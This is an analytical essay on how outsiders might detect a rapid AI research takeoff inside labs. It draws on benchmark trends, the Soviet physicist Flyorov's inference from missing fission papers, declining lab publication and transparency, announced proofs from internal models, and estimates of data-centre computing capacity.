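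METR faced this problem in 2026. Early that year, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* expressed doubt that METR could create software tasks that would stay hard enough to measure models until December. On November 20, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than its earlier ones.

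The models did less well on the open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone has to judge such work by hand, so outsiders will have fewer of these results to help them detect a change in the pace of AI progress.

Most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Labs can train models on the same kinds of task, because automatic checking also provides a training signal. Public scores can therefore rise faster than general ability. WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch found no acceleration, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Labs have not concentrated on training for those conditions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based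 estimates of the length of task AI can complete against data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

If AI became much better at choosing research directions, progress inside a lab might accelerate while scores on public mathematics and programming tests, which are already near their maximum, barely changed.

Labs may also tune their models to particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks that labs report in their own publications with ones they don't. Models scored slightly higher on the reported benchmarks, by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Tuning would make progress look faster than it was only if it increased over time, because a constant amount would raise every score without changing the slope.

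## How a Soviet physicist inferred the atomic bomb project from missing papers

Outsiders can test only the models that labs release, but they can also read what researchers publish. If papers on a subject suddenly stop, that may be a sign of secret work. In the best-known example, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, noticed in early 1942 that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that the United States was secretly working on an atomic bomb, and he warned his government. But Soviet spies had already sent Moscow a British report on the bomb, and historians disagree about how much his warning mattered.

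### How fission papers disappeared

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus, in Germany in December 1938 by bombarding uranium with particles called neutrons. If each split released new neutrons, these could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Physicists in several countries began testing whether this happened at once and published what they found. Soviet physicists learned of the discovery from foreign journals in February 1939, according to *Participation in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a history from the institute where Flyorov worked.

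Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, wanted his colleagues to stop publishing. He had worried about chain reactions since 1933, and had patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, how a patent was supposed to help. She was working for MIRI, an institute concerned with the risks of AI, on a study of early efforts to avert predicted problems.

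Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs Szilard's campaign for secrecy from letters and interviews. When Szilard raised the subject with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought they should assume it would work and take precautions.

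In March 1939 the Columbia physicists and a French team under Frédéric Joliot each found that fission releases neutrons. Szilard got his colleagues to ask the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay their papers. A laboratory in Washington and leading British physicists agreed to cooperate, but the French refused. They doubted that everyone would comply, and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who didn't. A mistaken press report had also led them to think the Americans had already announced the main result. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and the Columbia group published too.

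After war began in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany withheld their work on fission and anything else that might have military use. Americans kept publishing for most of another year. Szilard held back his own paper on reactor design, and in April 1940 he asked a US government committee to restrict publication. The only response came from an admiral, who suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

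Physicists soon began withholding results. Fermi reluctantly kept secret his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new element, later named plutonium, that would also undergo fission. Then, on June 15, 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter by two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the process Turner described. They had not seen the connection with fission, but other physicists had, and protests came from as far away as Britain.

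Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used the occasion to set up a review system. He asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by mail, approved some harmless ones for publication, and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so their authors would still get credit. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled all American publishing on fission, without government involvement.

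The system also covered plutonium. Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that a Berkeley team sent two letters to the *Physical Review* after discovering the element in December 1940. The journal waited until after the war to print the discovery papers, and APS News (2024) describes how its editor had to decide with incomplete information whether printing them was safe.

### Flyorov's search and his letters

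In 1940 Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. Soviet nuclear research stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941, and Flyorov joined the air force, but he wanted the work to resume. In December he got leave to speak to scientists whom the Academy of Sciences had evacuated to Kazan. He argued for studying chain reactions driven by fast neutrons, the kind a bomb would need. One listener found the talk serious and well-grounded, but the scientists made no decision.

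During his military service, Flyorov looked for new papers on uranium in his spare time and found that foreign journals had stopped publishing them, according to the biography *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. A weaker source, the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books, repeats a claim that the Soviets also became suspicious because no Americans responded to his 1940 discovery.

Popular versions of the story get some details wrong. Linda Hall Library says Flyorov searched journals "such as Physical Review Letters", which did not exist until 1958, and found nothing from the previous two years. Dyakov and Gurevich write that open papers on uranium disappeared in the middle of 1940, which matches the start of Breit's committee, so the American papers had been missing for a little under two years when Flyorov wrote to Stalin.

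That letter, from April 1942, was one of a series. Flerov had already written to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor, enclosing calculations and a sketch of a bomb that would work by bringing two pieces of uranium together very quickly. He told Stalin that once the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work in the Soviet Union. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, which quotes this passage, adds that Stalin may never have seen the letter. Nobody is sure what became of the originals, and in 2000 the historian German Goncharov published an article about distorted versions of the letters in print, so quotations from them need some caution. One letter did reach Sergei Kaftanov, who oversaw science at the State Defense Committee, which ran the Soviet war effort.

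According to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, Flyorov was already convinced that research on a bomb was urgent, and he became more determined when he found that the papers had stopped.

### Whether the letters changed Soviet policy

By then the Soviet government had much better evidence. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD committee had concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb, and that Britain could have the material in two or three years. A Soviet agent, almost certainly the British official John Cairncross, passed the committee's report to Moscow. It arrived in October 1941, six months before Flyorov wrote to Stalin.

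Nobody acted on it at first. According to the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), this was because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the information. Then Stalin received separate intelligence about German work on a bomb. On September 28, 1942, he signed an order to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

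Historians weigh the causes of the decision differently. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit intelligence reports with turning the Kremlin's attention to nuclear physics. The Wilson Center, which publishes translated documents from the period, credits both the reports and Stalin's own scientists. A critical review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, argues that Beria first told Stalin about the Allied plans in early 1942, which would be before or around the time of Flyorov's letter. Kaftanov, however, remembered the letters as an essential factor.

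The dates fit either explanation. Dyakov and Gurevich place the first government decisions in May 1942, a month after the letter to Stalin, and on June 5 a commission ordered Flyorov's recall from the army. But those decisions could also have followed from Beria's briefing. Kaftanov published his recollections in 1985, when the Soviet Union still dismissed talk of atomic spying as propaganda, so he could hardly have given the spies credit. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes a bitter dispute in Russia in the 1990s over whether scientists or spies deserved more credit for the country's nuclear weapons.

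The government had also received an earlier letter from a physicist. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) had asked for military work on atomic energy more than a year before. Maslov based his case on research papers, most of them published abroad, but his letter did not lead to a bomb project.

Kurchatov's reaction is the best evidence that intelligence mattered more than Flyorov's letters. He had Flyorov's calculations by the spring of 1942 and thought highly of them. But when officials showed him the MAUD report that autumn, he wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. The letters may have helped get Flyorov and other physicists back from the army, but they persuaded even a sympathetic expert less than the report did.

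The order of September 1942 created only a small project. As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for 400 more people for the main laboratory. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry* dates the high-priority effort to August 20, 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima. By 1951 the effort involved more than 600,000 people, including miners and construction workers.

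### What Flyorov could not learn from the gap

The missing papers were evidence that Americans were hiding work on fission, but Flyorov could not tell from them whether the work employed fifty people or fifty thousand. Anyone who read the MAUD report, by contrast, knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, how to obtain it and how long that would take.

He also could not work out the content of the withheld papers. German scientists measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Fermi's unpublished result would have corrected them. Knowing only that Fermi had stopped publishing would not have helped them, because he might have found either that carbon worked or that it didn't.

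Soviet physicists learned more about bomb design from a published paper than from the missing ones. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, wondered whether he should publish his method for calculating how much material a chain reaction needs, but did so in 1940. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used it in 1941 to estimate that a bomb would take about ten kilograms of uranium. The war kept their own paper out of print, and it did not appear until 1983.

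The gap was also a poor guide to timing. Breit's committee began withholding papers in June 1940, but President Roosevelt did not tell his advisers to explore a bomb until October 1941. If Flyorov had searched the journals in the autumn of 1940, he could have drawn the same conclusion from the same gap. He would have been right about the secrecy but wrong, or at best a year early, about a government drive to build a bomb. Once papers have stopped appearing, their number can't fall any further, so a reader could not tell from the gap when the work had grown from a few cautious physicists into an industry.

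### Readers who saw the same gap

Flyorov's success is weaker evidence than it seems that outsiders would notice a rapid AI takeoff. Anyone with access to a physics library could have noticed the missing papers, but they had been missing for well over a year before he raised the alarm. Even then, he had trouble persuading his colleagues, although Kurchatov, Khariton and Zeldovich followed the same literature.

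German physicists had at least as much reason to look. In Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the historian Serhii Plokhy reports that Werner Heisenberg later attributed his government's growing interest in nuclear physics to concern about an American bomb. This concern may not have come from missing papers, since the Germans had read the open papers of 1939 and Heisenberg envied the Americans their cyclotrons, machines useful for enriching uranium. The Germans still badly misjudged American progress. When Heisenberg, by then a prisoner in England, heard about Hiroshima, he at first refused to believe the weapon was an atomic bomb.

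It is much less clear how Japanese physicists or Western reporters interpreted the missing papers. People remember Flyorov because he wrote letters and turned out to be right. Someone who noticed the gap and did nothing would probably have left no record, so nobody can calculate how often expert readers drew the right conclusion.

Readers who saw the gap could also reasonably disagree about what it meant. Suppose the papers had a 90% chance of disappearing if there was a secret bomb project and a 10% chance if there wasn't, a likelihood ratio of 9. A physicist who already thought there was a 40% chance of an American project would raise it to 86%. One who started at 2%, because he thought a wartime bomb almost impossible, would reach only about 16%. These numbers are invented, but they show how Flyorov could be nearly certain while a colleague with the same journals saw no reason to take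 physicists away from other war work.

### When missing papers are informative

Flyorov had unusually favorable conditions for inferring a secret project. Physicists had published heavily on fission in 1939 and early 1940, so he knew what normal output looked like. American papers then stopped within weeks. If they had declined over several years, he might have thought that physicists were running out of easy problems. The missing authors included Fermi, who had a Nobel Prize and an obvious next experiment to do, and a scientist in that position rarely abandons a promising subject just as it becomes important.

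Flyorov noticed that papers were missing because he had worked on fission and knew which results should have come next. Someone without that training could have counted the papers but would not have known which absences were strange.

The missing papers also had few innocent explanations. British and German scientists were withholding everything of military interest, so their silence about fission revealed little. But American fission papers disappeared eighteen months before the United States entered the war in December 1941. If they had disappeared after Pearl Harbor, the reason might have been that physicists had moved to radar or other war work. Suppose that such a move would have emptied the journals 45% of the time without any bomb project. The likelihood ratio would then have been 2 instead of 9, and the physicist who started at 40% would have reached only 57%.

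The American physicists had hidden their results but not the fact that they were hiding something. Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, opens with a line in which the fictional civil servant Sir Humphrey Appleby says that keeping a secret also means hiding that there is one. Wellerstein similarly writes on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, in a discussion of the official American history of the bomb project, that people pay more attention to something if they notice an attempt to hide it. Breit's committee might have avoided this by letting a steady supply of harmless fission papers through, though each might have given a useful hint.

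The Soviet project was harder to detect from missing papers. The German invasion had stopped Soviet nuclear research in 1941, which gave physicists there an innocent reason not to publish. When some of them started secret work on a bomb in 1943, a foreign reader would have seen no change. In the late 1940s, American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb varied widely. The United States learned that it had one when a new system for detecting distant nuclear explosions picked up the first Soviet test, in August 1949. Holloway writes that without that system, the test might have remained secret too.

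## What AI companies still publish and what their silence shows

AI companies have become more secretive about their methods since about 2023. This happened gradually, whereas American physicists stopped publishing on fission within weeks in 1940. Much of the change came before anyone reported a large speedup in the companies' research, and they have an obvious commercial reason for secrecy, so their silence is weak evidence of a takeoff. Outsiders can learn more from the results companies choose to announce, such as the mathematical proofs OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026, which came from models they had not released.

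### How much publishing has declined

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They divided each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Google DeepMind, including the rest of Google, published 969 papers, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. Output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. But it also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no commercial models to protect, so some of the decline may come from the database or the search terms.

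The count also has gaps. Its main source, a public database called OpenAlex, contained no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They still seem to have missed the final version of OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. They also left out system cards, although Anthropic used one to disclose what Claude Mythos Preview could do. *How much of AI labs research is safety* uses the companies' own research pages instead, and counts 59 posts from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021 and 233 papers from DeepMind. DeepMind's current list starts in 2023, so it can't show whether the company used to publish more.

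A company can also publish a steady number of papers while its share of the field shrinks. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. If a company had 100 of those papers in each year, its share would have fallen from 8% to less than 1%. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the percentage of papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020.

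Neither kind of count shows whether companies are withholding their most useful work. Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) mentions more than 175 accepted papers at that year's NeurIPS, a major AI conference. That is about 3% of the 5,290 papers NeurIPS (2025) accepted. Google could present as many every year while withholding the few that would help a competitor most.

Citations are a better guide to which papers mattered. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. Industry produced 17 of the 100 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only six in 2024. Google still had authors on seven of the 2024 papers, as many as Stanford, presumably because the report puts papers written jointly with universities in a separate category. This evidence comes late, since the 2026 report's publication figures stop at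 2024, and the ranking can still change as newer papers gather citations.

### What companies leave out of their technical reports

A company can also publish a report on a new model without explaining how it built it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and described its training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training method and amount of computing, citing competition and safety. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates the industry's secrecy to GPT-3, but OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4.

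Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their largest models. In 2025, developers released 80 of 95 notable models without their training code, and only four with open-source training code. In 2020, the two groups were about equal in size.

Outsiders can recover some of the missing information. Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's hardware or architecture and, if it knows neither, from benchmark scores. Estimates from scores would be misleading in a software-only takeoff. If a lab found an algorithm that reached the same score with a tenth of the compute, an estimate based on that score would be ten times too high, and outsiders would mistake the better algorithm for a bigger training run.

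The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It scores companies on 100 kinds of information about their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports an average score of 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Compared with the previous year, OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six, Anthropic five, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37.

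Part of the drop comes from changes in the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, the researchers replaced some questions and made others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30%, and the researchers had to compile Anthropic's answers themselves. Scores had risen in 2024 largely because the researchers began asking for such reports, and companies used them to disclose things they had never published. The index therefore partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering.

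It is also a poor measure of what happens before a release. Because the index covers each company's flagship model, a company could score 100 while its staff used a much stronger one. Two of the 100 questions do bear on AI research automation. They cover how much computing a company used to build the model, including experiments, and how it divided that computing among the teams involved. A sudden change in those answers would be better evidence of a takeoff than a change in the total score, but training compute is among the subjects companies disclose least about.

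### Google DeepMind's stricter rules

The clearest account of how a lab decides what to withhold concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the company had tightened its review of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, in 2017.

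Staff gave several reasons for the rules, all of which could apply even if Google had no breakthrough to hide. Google wanted to stop competitors from using its research. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had also held back work in which its own models did poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Nolan (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

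The embargo would complicate any attempt to repeat Flyorov's inference. When a company starts delaying its papers by six months, none appear for six months, and then they come out at the old rate. An outsider who noticed the gap in the third month could not distinguish it from a permanent stop. Once the papers return, each one describes work that is at least six months old. If the lab had been progressing twice as fast during those six months, it would be ahead of the paper by what used to be a year's work.

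### How much silence should change an outsider's mind

OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, and DeepMind was publishing less by 2024. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had not doubled until late 2026. Since labs were already secretive without a large speedup, continued secrecy is only weak evidence of a takeoff. Suppose a lab has a 95% chance of withholding its best methods during a takeoff and an 85% chance otherwise. If the lab withholds them, an observer who thought a takeoff was 10% likely should raise that estimate to only about 11%.

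Openness would be more informative than silence. Under the same invented figures, a lab would have a 5% chance of publishing its best methods during a takeoff and a 15% chance otherwise. Seeing a lab publish them would lower the estimated probability of a takeoff from 10% to below 4%. No leading lab currently does so.

If a lab suddenly stopped publishing on one subject, that would be stronger evidence of a takeoff than general secrecy, especially if the lab kept publishing on other subjects and its rivals kept publishing on that one. For example, suppose a lab had a 20% chance of ending its publications on how AI agents can run machine-learning experiments during a takeoff, and a 4% chance otherwise. Seeing it do so would raise the estimated probability of a takeoff from 10% to 36%.

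How soon outsiders could notice depends on how much the lab used to publish. If papers come out at random times, the probability of seeing none in a given period is

P(no papers) = e^(−papers per year × years).

By Strauss and colleagues' figures, OpenAI averaged about 12 papers a year. If a quarter of them concerned one subject, a given six months would pass without a paper on it 22% of the time by chance, and a given year 5% of the time. Google DeepMind averaged about 185 papers a year, so a subject with a tenth of its output would have 18 or 19, and two months without one would be about as unusual as a year without one at OpenAI. Papers tend to cluster around conference deadlines, so an observer would have to wait longer than these figures suggest before treating a gap as meaningful. Looking for gaps works worst for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they publish so little.

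Known authors going quiet would also be worth investigating, as Fermi's silence was, but AI researchers change jobs often. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left the company, according to Nolan. DeepMind also moved most of the authors to other projects, some of them related to its Gemini models. Someone who saw only that these people had stopped publishing on proteins might suspect a secret discovery. To conclude that, an outsider would need to know that they still worked at the lab and on the same subject. Public job information can usually show whether they still work there, but it is much less likely to show what they work on.

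The strongest evidence would be a growing gap between what a lab's models can do and what published methods can explain. This would be harder to attribute to job changes or a new embargo. An outsider could track the gap by recording how long other researchers take to match each new result using published methods, but only if the lab reveals the result.

### What announced results reveal about hidden models

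Labs often want to show what their models can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), one of several reports by AI companies on the speed of their own research, argues that the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the labs. Mathematical proofs are especially useful to outsiders because they can be checked without access to the model or trust in the company.

On October 26, 2026, for example, OpenAI published its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a machine-checked proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described it on his blog that month. Many results in computer science relied on the hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables.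 Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input.

Anthropic's paper came out before the end of October, so within 15 days readers could infer that by October 16 the company had a model able to find a major new algorithm by itself. Outsiders waited six weeks for the test results of Claude Mythos Preview. A lab can publish a proof without preparing the model for customers. But by October 16, staff might already have been using the model for a week or for months.

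In the same month, both companies had AI that could refute the hypothesis, so neither seemed to be far ahead in this kind of mathematics. This would be weaker evidence if one company had heard about the other's work and looked for the same result.

The proof contains almost no information about how Anthropic trained the model. It explains why the algorithm works, but readers can't tell from it whether the model was general or specialized in mathematics. They also can't tell how many other problems the model failed to solve, because a company can publish only its successes. A model that solves one famous problem in ten is very different from one that solves one in a thousand. The proof doesn't show how much computing the search took, either. If the model needed an enormous amount, the lab might not be able to repeat the result often.

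A single proof is also poor evidence of a speedup. To estimate a rate of progress, an outsider needs at least two results of known difficulty. In May 2026, The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Five months later, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Nobody has a way to measure how much harder the later problem was. One problem may have been extremely difficult, while the other only required combining two known ideas.

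Companies also choose which discoveries to announce. A model that can discover a new algorithm for 3-SAT can presumably look for better training algorithms as well. A company gains prestige and loses little by publishing the 3-SAT result, whereas a better training algorithm is what its competitors most want. Outsiders could therefore see a long series of mathematical results and none of the discoveries that were speeding up AI research. The published results would still be a reason to take a takeoff more seriously, because they show that the labs have models able to do original work.

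### Universities and Chinese labs as a check

University researchers and Chinese companies are working on many of the same problems as the American labs and publish more of what they find. If they can match a closed model soon after its release, the closed lab's secret methods probably aren't far ahead. Suppose an American lab uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese lab matches it three months after the release. The Chinese lab is then six months behind the American lab's first use of the model. Some of that gap may come from the Chinese lab having fewer chips, so the lead in methods could be smaller.

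Evidence up to 2025 suggests that closed labs' lead was not growing. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* compares models on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, and finds that models with downloadable weights were catching up with closed ones. Stanford HAI also reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, does about as well on several benchmarks as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. This is mainly because OLMo's developers selected and cleaned their training data carefully, so outsiders didn't need a closed lab's secrets to do well on those benchmarks.

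A takeoff at one closed lab should reverse this trend. If the lab doubled its pace while everyone else continued as before, the gap would widen every month by a month of progress at the old pace, reaching six extra months after half a year. Outsiders would see this only after the lab released the models. If the whole industry accelerated, the gap might not widen at all.

Copying can also keep the gap small. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, and can gain much of that model's ability without learning how it was built. A Chinese lab's models could then stay three months behind while its own methods were a year behind. Wan and colleagues' index covers whether companies disclose that they derived a model from another one, but many companies don't disclose even basic facts about their models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which offer their models for download, scored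 only 32 and 26. Anyone can examine the weights of these models, but the weights don't include a record of the training data or the failed experiments.

University papers are a better source of methods, though academics can rarely test them at the scale of a frontier lab. Stanford HAI counts one notable model from academia in 2025 and 87 from industry. The supply of open research also depends on where researchers work. Bratton (2026) reports in The Information that the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski is trying to stop academics from moving to large companies and to encourage them to publish openly.

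Outsiders could also use announced proofs to estimate how far public models are behind internal ones. They could give a released model the 3-SAT problem and see whether it finds a fast algorithm by itself. The model's training data would have to end before October 2026, since a later model might have been trained on the answer. If many attempts with plenty of computing failed, the internal model was probably much stronger, or the lab had a better way of directing it. If one succeeded, the hidden lead in this kind of work might be small. In either case, outsiders would not learn how far ahead the lab was in designing its next model.

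## What chip purchases, capital spending and power use reveal

A lab chooses which papers and proofs to publish, but it has less control over what people learn about its computing. AI models run on chips in data centers, which can use as much electricity as a city, and building one involves suppliers, lenders and local officials. Outsiders can often estimate a frontier lab's computing capacity to within 30 or 40%. They can't see how much of it goes to research and how much to customers, which matters more for detecting a takeoff. If a takeoff needed more chips, the new data centers would be visible years ahead but would look like ordinary growth. A takeoff driven only by better software might leave no physical trace.

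### From chip orders to a running data center

Contracts and loans are often the first visible signs of new computing capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had committed at least $542 billion to future computing and infrastructure, according to its October 2026 filing to go public. Some of that capacity won't start until sometime between 2028 and 2031. Outsiders learned the total only because Anthropic was about to sell shares.

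Almost none of this appeared in Anthropic's own capital spending. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). By the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies own the buildings and chips, so the investment appears in their accounts. Their lenders leave records too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged in early 2026 before the company's revenue surged.

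Chip makers report their sales every quarter. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses these reports to estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Sales figures give only a short warning. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips start work six weeks to six months after they are sold, and sellers don't publish their accounts until some weeks after the quarter ends.

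Company accounts rarely show who will use the chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, wrote in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting Nvidia chips from cloud providers. Epoch AI concludes that this was OpenAI, mainly because OpenAI describes itself in those words. Customs records help show which country chips end up in, but not which company uses them.

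Construction gives much more warning. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that data centers take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. Free satellite images show land being cleared and roofs being added. Sharper commercial images show cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Because the backup generators burn diesel, builders also need air-quality permits, and the applications usually list how many generators there will be and how large.

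Permits describe plans, which can change. At OpenAI's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, the builder planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but they were still offline in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. OpenAI also intended to expand the site to 2,100 megawatts (MW), but then moved the planned expansion elsewhere. Microsoft took the 900 MW site next door.

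A large data center almost always connects to the electricity grid eventually, and some grid operators announce big new customers. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, did so in 2024. But a company in a hurry can start with its own gas turbines, as at Abilene, where on-site gas and the grid both supply power. The turbines' air-quality permit is then a better guide to the opening date than any grid record.

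Confirming that a data center is running is harder than finding it. The roof doesn't show whether the machines underneath are on, so Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones. In spring 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimated that four of Abilene's eight buildings were operating. If Cleanview was right that the third and fourth buildings were not operating, that estimate was about twice the true capacity, even though Abilene is one of the most closely watched sites in the world.

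As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data center database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Data centers below 100 MW are easy to miss, and some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model to companies, so paying clients may know more than the public.

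### From megawatts to computation at one site

Abilene has enough public data to estimate its IT power, the power available to computing equipment. Epoch AI found six indications of the site's total power capacity, including the size of the substations, the cooling equipment and the gas turbines. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Some of that power runs cooling and lighting. Epoch usually divides by 1.4 to allow for such overheads outside the biggest cloud companies, which leaves 105 MW of IT power per building, or 840 MW for eight buildings. The current figure in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on November 1, 2026, is 824 MW.

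To get the number of chips, assume that all of them are Nvidia B200s in the most common type of server. Each chip, with its share of the server, needs 1,833 watts, and networking and other equipment add 14%:

chips = 824,000,000 / (1,833 × 1.14) ≈ 394,000.

Analysts usually express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that together would have the same peak speed. One B200 equals about 2.53 H100s, so Abilene has about 997,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch, which believes the site also contains some newer B300 chips, puts the figure at 1,019,000, or 2% more.

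An H100 can perform at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ simple calculations per second in the 8-bit format that labs commonly use for training, so the whole site can perform about 2 × 10²¹ per second. Real training never reaches this peak, but if the chips ran at 40% of it for 90 days, they would complete about 6 × 10²⁷ calculations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

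The result is approximate. Epoch expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, which gives a range from about 710,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The result also depends on the type of chip. If Abilene had H100s instead of B200s, the same electricity would support only about 567,000 of them.

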